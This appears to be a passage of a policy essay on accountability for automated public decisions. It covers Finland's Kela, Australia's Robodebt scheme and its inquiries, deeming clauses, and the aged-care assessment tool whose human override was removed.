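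It is also clearer once someone has found the error. The authority must then act without delay and record the error, its effects and the remedy. The government thought some errors would require an authority to suspend the procedure, or the faulty part of it, until it was fixed. The act does not name the official who can order this. A quality controller may have to ask a superior to do it. A superior who kept the system running after a written warning would be an obvious person to question, and the warning ought to be on file.

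Before the law, Kela had told the Chancellor of Justice that its records always made it possible to identify the responsible unit and official. The Chancellor replied that the chain between an act and its consequence could become so long and complicated that holding anyone liable would be practically impossible, or at least very unlikely. The 2023 law also relies on a chain of documents, but improves on Kela's version by attaching a legal duty to each step. This helps little when harm results from several small oversights, none serious enough to be an offence.

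### Kela's plans for automation

Kela plans to raise the share of its benefit decisions made by software from about 20% to about 80%, according to a February report in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), an unofficial English version of Finnish plain-language news. It plans to start with benefits such as survivors' pensions, using a new system from the United States that costs almost 600 million euros. Perhaps 1,000 jobs could be lost. Minna van Gerven, a professor of social policy, warned that automation could reduce the role of human judgment.

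Kela argues that automating routine work makes its service faster and better, and frees staff to advise and support customers. This seems hard to reconcile with the loss of 1,000 jobs, unless automation saves a great deal of time. With fewer claims specialists, Kela would also have fewer people who can recognise a wrong decision from experience. It will need such people to write the rules, check the results and handle the review requests that software is not allowed to decide.

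According to *Clear News*, the law does not allow full automation of discretionary benefits such as social assistance. But Kela's list of automated decisions already includes some refusals of social assistance, for instance when an applicant has not submitted bank statements and nothing else prevents automated processing. Kela says it automates only where the facts are indisputable. It is easy to establish that a statement is missing, but the reason may be less clear. An applicant who was too ill to send it has to request a review before a person considers the illness.

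Kela remains responsible for the rules even if it buys the system from a supplier, and its own staff must make and approve the legal choices. If the product applies a correct rule incorrectly, Kela must get it repaired, which may mean asking the supplier. Kela could then be responsible for an error that only the supplier's engineers can fix, and those engineers have no official liability under the 2023 law. Kela's control will depend partly on its contract, including how quickly the supplier must make changes and whether Kela can switch off one faulty procedure without stopping all payments.

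Kela is also due to stop naming the claims specialists who decide the remaining cases. To protect staff from threats and harassment, its benefit decisions would give contact details for customer service instead. Kela (2025) announced that parliament had approved amendments to the law governing Kela on 18 November 2025, and that they would take effect in stages from January 2026. Removing the names also required a change to a decree, which the ministry was due to prepare by the end of February 2026. Auli Valli-Lintu, Kela's director of legislative development, said that it would still be possible to find out who had made a decision, so customers' legal rights were not at risk.

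This is a reasonable trade if Kela keeps reliable records and gives out the name when someone has a legal need for it. The specialist remains formally responsible, and a prosecutor or ombudsman can still identify them. But a claimant can no longer directly contact the person who read the file, and must rely on customer service to find them. The easiest names for a claimant to find may then be those of the people named in Kela's deployment decisions, who have never seen the claim.

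The same amendments give the National Audit Office the right to audit whether Kela's operations are lawful, appropriate and efficient. Unlike an appeals board, the office could examine a rule that affects thousands of people even if none of them has complained.

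## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used software to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. It began with pilots in 2015 and ended in November 2019. The Finnish tax agency was at fault for automating decisions without proper legislation. In Robodebt, the rule the software applied was also unlawful, and government lawyers had pointed out the problem before the scheme started.

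Mulgan's *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (2024) describes how two departments, each with its own minister, divided the work. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran the scheme from day to day. The Department of Social Services was responsible for general policy and the Social Security Act 1991.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later established most of the facts. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the commission, which heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Her overview of the scheme appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

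### How averaging created debts

Human Services had compared recipients' declared income with tax records for years. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files in which an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific payment details.

Robodebt treated the tax records as enough to prove a debt, unless the recipient could show otherwise:

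1. Software compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or simply confirmed the yearly figure, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. If a fortnight's share was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department demanded the difference.

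The legislation based each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a A$500 benefit in each. Under a simplified version of the rules, the first A$100 earned each fortnight does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Each fortnight | At work | On benefit |
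| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | Not relevant | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

The reduction is half of A$900, or A$450, so over 13 fortnights the person appears to owe A$5,850 when they actually owe nothing. The scheme also added a 10% penalty to debts, which here would bring the total to A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 the person had received.

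Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have done no harm in this example if the employer had given the exact dates of a single block of work, because the software averaged earnings over the period the employer stated. But employers only had to state the tax year. The method therefore worked worst for people with casual or seasonal jobs, who were especially likely to move on and off benefits.

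Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department had said on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online, and it told compliance officers to send them back to the website. People who confirmed the yearly figure online received no warning that the software would use their answer to calculate a debt.

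Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years. At that response rate, about 520,000 would have gone ahead without any contact. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked.

The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without testing the screens on users or properly evaluating the pilots. Because of software faults, the system sometimes counted the same earnings twice when employers' names did not match, or deleted income that people had already declared. These faults made more debts wrong, but averaging would have produced false debts even without them.

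### Who controlled the scheme

Secretaries, the public servants who head departments, answered to ministers, and ministers answered to parliament. The power to see, change or stop the rule was spread more widely. Some of the powers in the table are inferred from what each group did.

| Who | What they could do | What they could not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontline compliance officers | Report problems and help individual recipients | Change averaging or stop the scheme |
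| Managers who designed it | Change the rule and decide how to describe it to others | Make averaging lawful without new legislation |
| Departmental lawyers | Compare the rule with the legislation and advise against it | Stop the scheme or make anyone act on their advice |
| Secretaries | Order outside legal advice, change the rule or suspend the system | Change the legislation |
| Ministers | Reject or end the scheme, or propose legislation | Check the legal details of every proposal themselves |

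Compliance officers lost the most control. They had previously decided whether a debt existed, but the aim was now to remove them from the process where possible. Helping one recipient find old payslips did not help others whose income the software had averaged in the same way. Staff raised concerns, but *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that some felt silenced and left the public service.

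Senior officials and ministers all had the power to stop the scheme. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 after public criticism and restarted it later that year. The method was also simple enough that a secretary or minister could have worked through the example above in a few minutes.

### Removing averaging from the proposal

Lawyers at Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A separate policy opinion reached a similar conclusion and added that the debts might be wrong. Also in 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, raised concerns about putting the proposal forward without testing.

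Human Services then wrote to the two ministers in February 2015, telling them that, according to Social Services, the proposal would need new legislation. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and the necessary legal changes. Yet by 3 March the draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it stated that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

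The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructed how this happened. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials on 27 February that the revised scheme would not use averaging, although he knew it would. To support the claim, he deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal.

However, this lie cannot fully explain the approval. By 25 March the same two officials had realised that the scheme did use averaging, and they no longer thought it needed legislation. Human Services had persuaded them that it was much like an older practice, in which compliance officers averaged income only after failing to find better evidence. Two of the officials who developed the scheme had honestly believed this from the start. But under Robodebt nobody had to look for better evidence before the software averaged the income.

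The Royal Commission had taken a harder view. It did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed that the proposal no longer needed legislation, whether because it had dropped averaging or for some other reason. The anti-corruption commission later heard more evidence about what individuals believed, so its account of their honesty is probably more reliable. Even if they were honest, their conduct was not much better, because they already had legal advice that contradicted their new view and did not ask a lawyer whether the comparison with the old practice was sound. The anti-corruption commission concluded that, with competent independent advice, the proposal would very likely have been approved only with new legislation, "if at all".

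Some Human Services officials may never have seen the text of the 2014 advice. SBS reported that Holmes, summarising the evidence at a hearing, said Social Services had legal advice on data matching and had not given it to Human Services. But Human Services' managers knew the advice's conclusion, because their department had passed it on to the ministers.

### What the Ombudsman did not see

By the end of 2016, recipients and the press were saying that the debts were wrong and possibly unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked the Department of Social Services for any legal advice on income averaging.

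Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's first reply. In a second reply, on 1 March, the department disclosed the advice but gave an explanation that Wilson knew was misleading. It said that the lawyers had considered a different proposal, that Human Services had since adjusted how it would use averaging, and that Social Services had therefore stopped asking for legislation. The department also supplied new legal advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that this advice was incorrect and that its author had written it under pressure.

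In April 2017 the Ombudsman found that the system was operating consistently with the legislation. The scheme resumed and ran for more than two more years with the apparent approval of an independent body. An ombudsman depends heavily on information from the agency, and here the people who had to account for their conduct also selected the documents. The Royal Commission also called the Ombudsman's office ineffective, because the averaging method was open to question regardless of what the departments said about their advice.

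Other warnings came from inside Human Services and from its contractors. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reported that one witness, Gladman, urged the department to seek urgent advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm. Gladman doubted that averaging could work for students with only occasional jobs. A colleague, Carmody, did not recall hearing these legal concerns. The New Daily (2023) reported that the consultancy PwC found many flaws under a contract worth nearly A$1 million but never delivered its final report.

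Social Services finally asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice in 2018. The firm's draft advice was unfavourable, and the department left it as a draft. Lawyers Weekly reports that the secretary of Social Services said she first learned of it in November 2019. When a department does not want an answer, leaving advice unfinished lets officials say they are still waiting for it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

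The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the legislation. The government's own lawyers had suspected this in 2014, but it did not stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019.

### A failure of people or of automation

Mulgan's ten lessons are about how public servants should act, and none is about software. Mulgan urges them to uphold the law, tell the truth, keep records, allow time to assess risks, and balance loyalty to ministers with independence. They should also cooperate within their departments, share information with other departments, listen to outside groups, and be open with oversight bodies and with the people a decision affects. Mulgan blames the illegality mainly on heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior managers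 who did not seek an independent opinion.

Good evidence supports treating Robodebt as a failure of people. The averaging rule was simple arithmetic, and no learning system or trade secret hid it. In 2015, Human Services ran a manual version in which staff raised debts from the tax figures when recipients did not respond. A department that used only paper files could have broken the law in the same way.

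Without automation, Human Services could not have taken the unlawful shortcut nearly as often. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the department had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. At that rate, 866,857 reviews would have taken about 29 years. The government expected those reviews to save A$1.1 billion, and the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell knew manual investigation would make the scheme "physically and economically untenable". Automation made the shortcut worth taking, because the savings depended on not investigating each case.

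The scheme also removed the people most likely to notice that a debt was false. A compliance officer who telephoned a student would soon have learned about the months the student hadn't worked. Once the department stopped making these calls, managers had to get that information from complaints, journalists and tribunal cases. A recipient who won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could have their debt cancelled, but the rule stayed in place for everyone else.

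Some officials had a real excuse. A frontline officer could not change the rule, and a Social Services official who believed Withnell in late February 2015 did not know that the scheme used averaging. Nobody could have known exactly how many debts were false without checking the cases. But senior officials could have checked a sample, finished the legal advice or asked for a better opinion, and those with the authority to do so kept the scheme running. This fits Schmitz and Bryson's view that the technology does not remove responsibility.

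The case for blaming ministers is harder to settle. Morrison agreed in writing that legal changes were necessary, then took a proposal to Cabinet that said they were not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he saw no inconsistency. His department's budget submission contained 51 proposals, and committee members relied on short summaries from the finance department. If Morrison had asked why the advice had changed, his officials would probably have told him they now understood the scheme better.

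That is a fair reason not to call him dishonest, but a less convincing excuse for not asking. The question would have taken a minute, and a written answer would have required someone at Social Services to explain why the 2014 advice no longer applied. The officials who knew how averaging worked told Cabinet nothing about it, while the ministers formally accountable for the scheme relied on those officials to raise any legal problem.

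### Repayments and penalties

Official counts of the people affected vary. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) gives a minister's figure of 433,000 victims and reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,970 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

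The government cancelled the debts and promised to repay what it had collected through averaging. Recipients had also brought a class action, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led to a new claim that officials had knowingly misused their powers, which the government agreed in September 2025 to settle for a further A$475 million. Taxpayers funded both settlements, and no official had to contribute.

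The Royal Commission's findings also led to the referral of 16 people to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards of conduct. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct, 97 times in all. It named two of them, the former secretaries of Human Services Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Most of the 12 had already left the public service, and the few who remained faced penalties such as demotions and fines.

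Holmes separately referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in a chapter that stayed sealed to protect possible court cases. In April 2024, the commission decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and recommended that someone else reconsider the decision. The commission began investigating in April 2025. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, held 35 days of private hearings, and the commission published the results on 11 March 2026.

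| Person | What the Royal Commission alleged | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Did nothing to correct a misleading Cabinet proposal | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
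| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legality in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Helped to mislead Cabinet's expenditure committee and tried to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

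The two inquiries addressed slightly different questions. The anti-corruption commission examined whether each person had acted dishonestly or breached public trust. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme, but wrote that even serious maladministration is often not corruption.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution. Both made important admissions to the commission, which could compel them to answer. Their answers helped it find out what had happened, but the law prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not think the remaining evidence could prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both had also retired, so they could no longer face most workplace penalties.

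Morrison welcomed the result and, as AAP reported, blamed the departments' advice. Critics in The Point (2026) objected that the scheme's architects had escaped accountability. The government said in Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the investigations following the Royal Commission were complete. It released the sealed chapter that month.

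The commission made no new recommendations because it thought the Royal Commission's were sufficient. The Royal Commission had recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, and that officials have a duty to help the Ombudsman. The government told the commission in February 2026 that it had made both sets of changes. The Royal Commission also wanted a consistent law on automated decisions and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. The rules on budget proposals would have made Withnell's deletion much harder to hide, though they depend on somebody asking for legal advice.

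It is less clear whether staff can now speak safely. In July 2026 a Services Australia employee alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

### Liability for negligence

Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the 2021 settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". In a passage that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, Murphy wrote that ministers and senior public servants should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". Corruption findings generally require dishonesty, so they generally don't cover an official who carelessly approves an unlawful rule but sincerely believes in it.

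That official, or at least the department, could be liable for negligence. A claimant would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. The class action included a negligence claim but settled before a court decided whether the government owed recipients a duty of care. Australian courts are cautious about imposing such a duty on public bodies carrying out legislation, partly because it might conflict with those bodies' other duties.

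Making departments liable would help victims and give finance ministries a reason to worry about bad software. It would do less to change how individual officials behave, since the public would again pay. Personal liability would put more pressure on officials, but could make them refuse to approve useful automation or ask lawyers to review every minor change. It would also be hard to decide who had been careless when managers, lawyers and two departmental secretaries had all handled the same proposal.

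Finland's 2023 law is one way to narrow that problem. Under a similar law, a particular person in Human Services would have had to approve income averaging as lawful before the software used it. An official who honestly thought that averaging was an old and accepted practice might still have approved it, but a court could have asked that official what legal advice they had read.

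## Australia after Robodebt: named decision-makers and assessors without override

Australian legislation often uses a deeming clause to make a minister or the secretary of a department formally responsible for a computer's decisions. In the aged-care system that Australia adopted in November 2025, by contrast, a person formally decides how much home care the government will fund for each applicant, but has to approve whatever level the software produces.

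### Deeming clauses and what they achieve

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the Australian government's bills. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a department that wants software to make decisions needs express authority in legislation, and "a natural person must be nominated" as having ultimate responsibility. Legislation typically does this by providing that a computer's decision is "taken to be made by the nominated person". That person is usually the minister, the secretary or a chief executive. (The guidance also lets departments nominate an entity with its own legal personality, which hardly fits the requirement of a natural person.)

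Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, a typical example, lets the secretary arrange for computer programs under the secretary's control to make any decision the secretary may make under social security law, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. Britain's version, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, allows a computer to make the minister's benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. That officer is at least expected to be involved with the computer, but the section gives the officer no power over the rules.

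An Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), shows what can go wrong when software produces a letter and no clause specifies whose decision it is. In 2014 the tax office wrote to tell Mr Pintarich that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later told him that he still owed interest. An officer had typed some details into a computer template but had not read the letter before it went out. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter was not a decision. In their view, a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and nobody at the tax office had gone through that process. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as computers took over the work, and that an authority should not be able to disown something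 it had presented as a decision.

On the majority's reasoning, the less an official thinks about an automated letter, the weaker the recipient's position. The tax office benefited because its officer had not paid attention. The same reasoning could hurt someone who wants to challenge a computer's refusal, because much of Australian administrative law allows review only of a "decision", and the refusal might not count as one.

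A deeming clause removes that obstacle. If software cancels a benefit, the law treats the cancellation as the secretary's decision, so the claimant can appeal against it and a court can order the secretary to correct it. The clause does not make an unlawful output lawful, because the secretary could not lawfully have made that decision either.

The clause gives the secretary no knowledge of the cancellation or the reason for it. Finland's Constitutional Law Committee rejected a similar clause as artificial, but the Finnish clause was meant to satisfy the constitutional rule on officials' personal liability. An Australian clause is only meant to give people a decision to challenge, and it does that well. It is misleading only when a government offers it as proof that a person is in charge.

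The previous version of this guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), said more about control. It distinguished the person who arranges for the software to be used from the person who controls it, since a minister might do the first and a secretary the second. The person who arranged its use would usually have to take reasonable steps to ensure that a human could validly have made the same decisions. The guidance also told departments to expect that this person would have a power to substitute their own decision if the computer's was not "the correct or preferable one", and to consider whether the person should have a duty to think about using that power. Without such a duty the power may have little effect, because a secretary learns of a wrong decision only when someone complains.

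The March 2026 version no longer contains these passages. It still assumes that some legislation will let a person substitute a decision, but refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for the safeguards the government currently requires. The note is a starting point for drafting and does not state official policy, so the government may not have dropped the safeguards. Still, the note itself covers in some detail how to name a responsible person, but includes very little about what that person should be able to do.

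### Jobseekers' payments and a change in the law

Section 6A describes the programs as being under the secretary's control, but the Targeted Compliance Framework shows that this can mean little in practice. The framework, in use since July 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other requirements attached to their benefits. Software suspends a payment until the person complies and counts failures. A person who fails repeatedly can lose part of the benefit and eventually all of it.

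In April 2022 a change in the law gave decision-makers discretion over whether to cancel a payment, so they had to consider the jobseeker's circumstances. The agencies did not change their process to match. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the agencies had cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without the consideration the law required.

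Each of the 964 people had a right to appeal, but to use it well they would have had to know that the law had changed and that nobody had applied the change to them. The responsible department was itself slow to notice the omission. Appeals are a poor way to find such an error because each person sees only their own cancellation, which looks normal after several missed appointments.

The employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check the whole framework. In its 2025 review, Deloitte found defects in the system and could not trace the software's rules back to the legislation. Deloitte later refunded part of its fee because the report contained invented references produced by generative AI, but the department said the findings still stood. A secretary in this position can order a change to the software or switch it off, and the department did pause cancellations. But if nobody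 can match the rules to the legislation, the secretary cannot know whether the decisions made in their name are lawful. In Robodebt, officials had legal advice that pointed to the problem, whereas here unlawful decisions continued for two years without anyone needing to hide anything.

### How the aged-care tool assigns funding

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first need an assessment. The department responsible for health and ageing pays outside organisations to carry out these assessments under five-year contracts. The contracts are worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days.

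An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The program then assigns a funding level. A second person, the "assessment delegate", has the legal power to decide the level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law, describe three steps in the calculation:

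1. The program scores what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how far the person's existing help already meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

The legally binding Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps. The third uses regression equations that departmental staff or their advisers fitted to data from earlier assessments. An official noted in October 2025 that the Rules do not specify these equations. The same official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That was true for anyone who had the equations, but an applicant who had only the Rules could not have recalculated the result. A separate algorithm puts people in a priority category for receiving the care.

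### Removing the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance from the department had promised assessors the power to override the result, but the department withdrew it before the tool went into use. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act took effect, the department published a revised assessment manual. Assessors could still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to change the level of ongoing home support the program assigned.

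The button stayed in the software. Anyone who pressed it had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any use outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. The department promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but an organisation whose income depends on the contract has a reason to discourage its staff from using the button at all. The department could have treated the same records as evidence of where the formula fails, for example if many assessors tried to raise the level assigned to people with a particular disease.

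Officials knew the change would be unpopular. One of the questions they prepared for began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Their answer was that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the tool, and that the department would review and update the formula. In another prepared answer, they ruled out overrides for First Nations people but said assessors should consider using culturally appropriate questionnaires within the tool.

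The department argued that delegates could not lawfully approve a level other than the one the program produced, because section 81-10 of the Rules sets the criteria for each level. An official who refused to follow the unlawful rule in Robodebt's software would have been right, but an aged-care delegate who approves a higher level than the formula allows breaks the law, however sensible the decision.

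Responsibility and control are divided as follows, although some of the limits are inferred from the Rules:

| Who | What they can do about a home-support level | What they cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessor | Choose the questionnaires and record the answers | Replace the result |
| Assessment delegate | Make the legal decision, and ask for the correction of an error within 42 days | Approve a different level |
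| Departmental reviewer | Change a decision if the applicant asks within 28 days | Ignore the criteria in the Rules |
| Government | Change the formula, amend the Rules or stop using the tool | Make its own Rules exempt from review by parliament |

The delegate is in a more awkward position than a secretary under a deeming clause. Nobody believes that the secretary looked at a particular claimant's file, but the delegate may have read the whole assessment and disagreed with the outcome before approving it. The delegate's accountability is nominal, but because a person approves every decision, the process looks on paper like the human review that critics of automation ask for.

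Because assessors control the answers, one who is sure that the program has set a level too low may be tempted to go back and describe the person as less capable. Sometimes this would correct a real mistake, but at other times it would put a false answer on the record to get a fair result, and the department would then use the distorted data to update its formula.

### What the trial tested

The 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department asked the actuarial consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding assessments for a year. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding, and said the possible presence of a human decision-maker was an important condition of their opinion.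 Their scope did not include whether the system would work well enough without one.

The data also had gaps. Assessors had completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression for fewer than 3% of people, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Few assessors used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The department cited the trial when asked whether the program's answers are better than a delegate's when the two disagree. The trial cannot show that they are, although none of this makes the formula wrong.

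Liao cites evidence given to a Senate hearing that the department had never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. This seems to contradict the department's figure of 22,000, but both can be true if the trial tested the questions and the department later introduced the formula without trialling it. The Ombudsman's later account supports this reading.

### Complaints and wrong results

Applicants asked for 989 reviews between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Per month, that is about ten times as many. The department had finalised 606, and Liao gives the outcome of most of them:

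| Outcome | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers confirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed about 59% of them. That rate is high, but it is weak evidence about other applicants, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case. If assessments continued at about the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review. Many of the rest may have been satisfied, but others may have been too ill or tired to object within 28 days.

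Review is also limited. The reviewer can correct a wrong answer or consider new information, but presumably has to apply the same criteria as the delegate. If the answers were right but the formula suits the person badly, the reviewer probably can't lawfully change the result.

Some applicants who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened received a lower level of support, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The assessment tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of cases of motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months, and in June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for them. HelloCare (2026) reported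 that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities and had ordered a review.

The pathway helps people with one well-known disease, which has organised advocates. Someone with a rarer condition that progresses just as fast would still depend on the formula. A general override would cover both groups without the government having to identify each one first.

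Critics have also questioned the design of the tool, which combines 11 clinical questionnaires, each with its own error rate. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that these errors compound, but they can also partly cancel out, so this does not prove that the results are poor. The article's stronger point is that no study has measured how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, so neither the department nor its critics can say how good the formula is.

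### The government's defence and the escalation route

The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited money fairly, so that people with similar needs get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Overrides could favour applicants with persistent families or sympathetic assessors, and more money for them might mean a longer wait for others. But standardisation treats people with similar needs alike only if the program records everything that matters. Two people with identical scores may have quite different needs, and a delegate who has read both files may be the only person who knows this.

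Rae said in March that the tool was "doing a good job" and, when an interviewer asked whether a human could override it, replied that "an algorithm is just a process". In July he told parliament that the assessment system contained no artificial intelligence (quoted in Brown, *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*). The audit office also describes the algorithm as rules-based, and it does not learn while in use. But the complaint was about who had the final say, and a delegate who must accept the algorithm's result is equally constrained whether it comes from a simple formula or a neural network.

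*Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reported that a three-month review that health minister Mark Butler announced in June did not include human oversight. Opposition senator Anne Ruston then proposed a bill to let qualified assessors change the tool's result on clinical grounds. It would also require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. Opposition, Green and independent senators passed the bill on 2 July, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. Labor has enough votes in the House of Representatives to block it.

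The same day, Rae conceded that humans would be able to review results in extenuating circumstances. According to The Weekly SOURCE (2026), the plan would let a delegate who disagrees with a result refer the case to the "System Governor", the Act's title for the secretary of the department. The government expects this route to open in January 2027.

This arrangement gives the power to override to the office-holder who also runs the system, so reports of bad results would reach someone able to have the formula changed. That is better than naming a secretary who never hears of them. The drawback is that the secretary is too far from individual cases. Review requests were arriving at a rate of about 1,700 a year, which would fill a full working year at even an hour each. The secretary would have to pass most of them to staff who have never met the applicant, while the delegate who knows the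 case could only refer it. Organisations that the department has already warned about overrides may also hesitate to refer many cases.

Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the plan but wanted details on how people could appeal. Applicants would need to know, for instance, whether they can ask for a referral themselves and what happens if the delegate refuses.

### The Ombudsman's findings

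The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) records the commissioners' support in April for an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office reported on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the office's conclusion that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The office found that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published material about the classification algorithm three weeks before the report, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

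The department again cited the 22,000 trial assessments, and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that these trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool, under earlier legislation. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or find out how often they were wrong. His criticism concerns people's inability to understand a result or get someone to change it, so it would stand even if the formula were accurate.

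He recommended legislation that would let a delegate substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its narrower escalation process. According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), a Senate committee also called for immediate changes to the law in its interim report in November, and linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care. The government has announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

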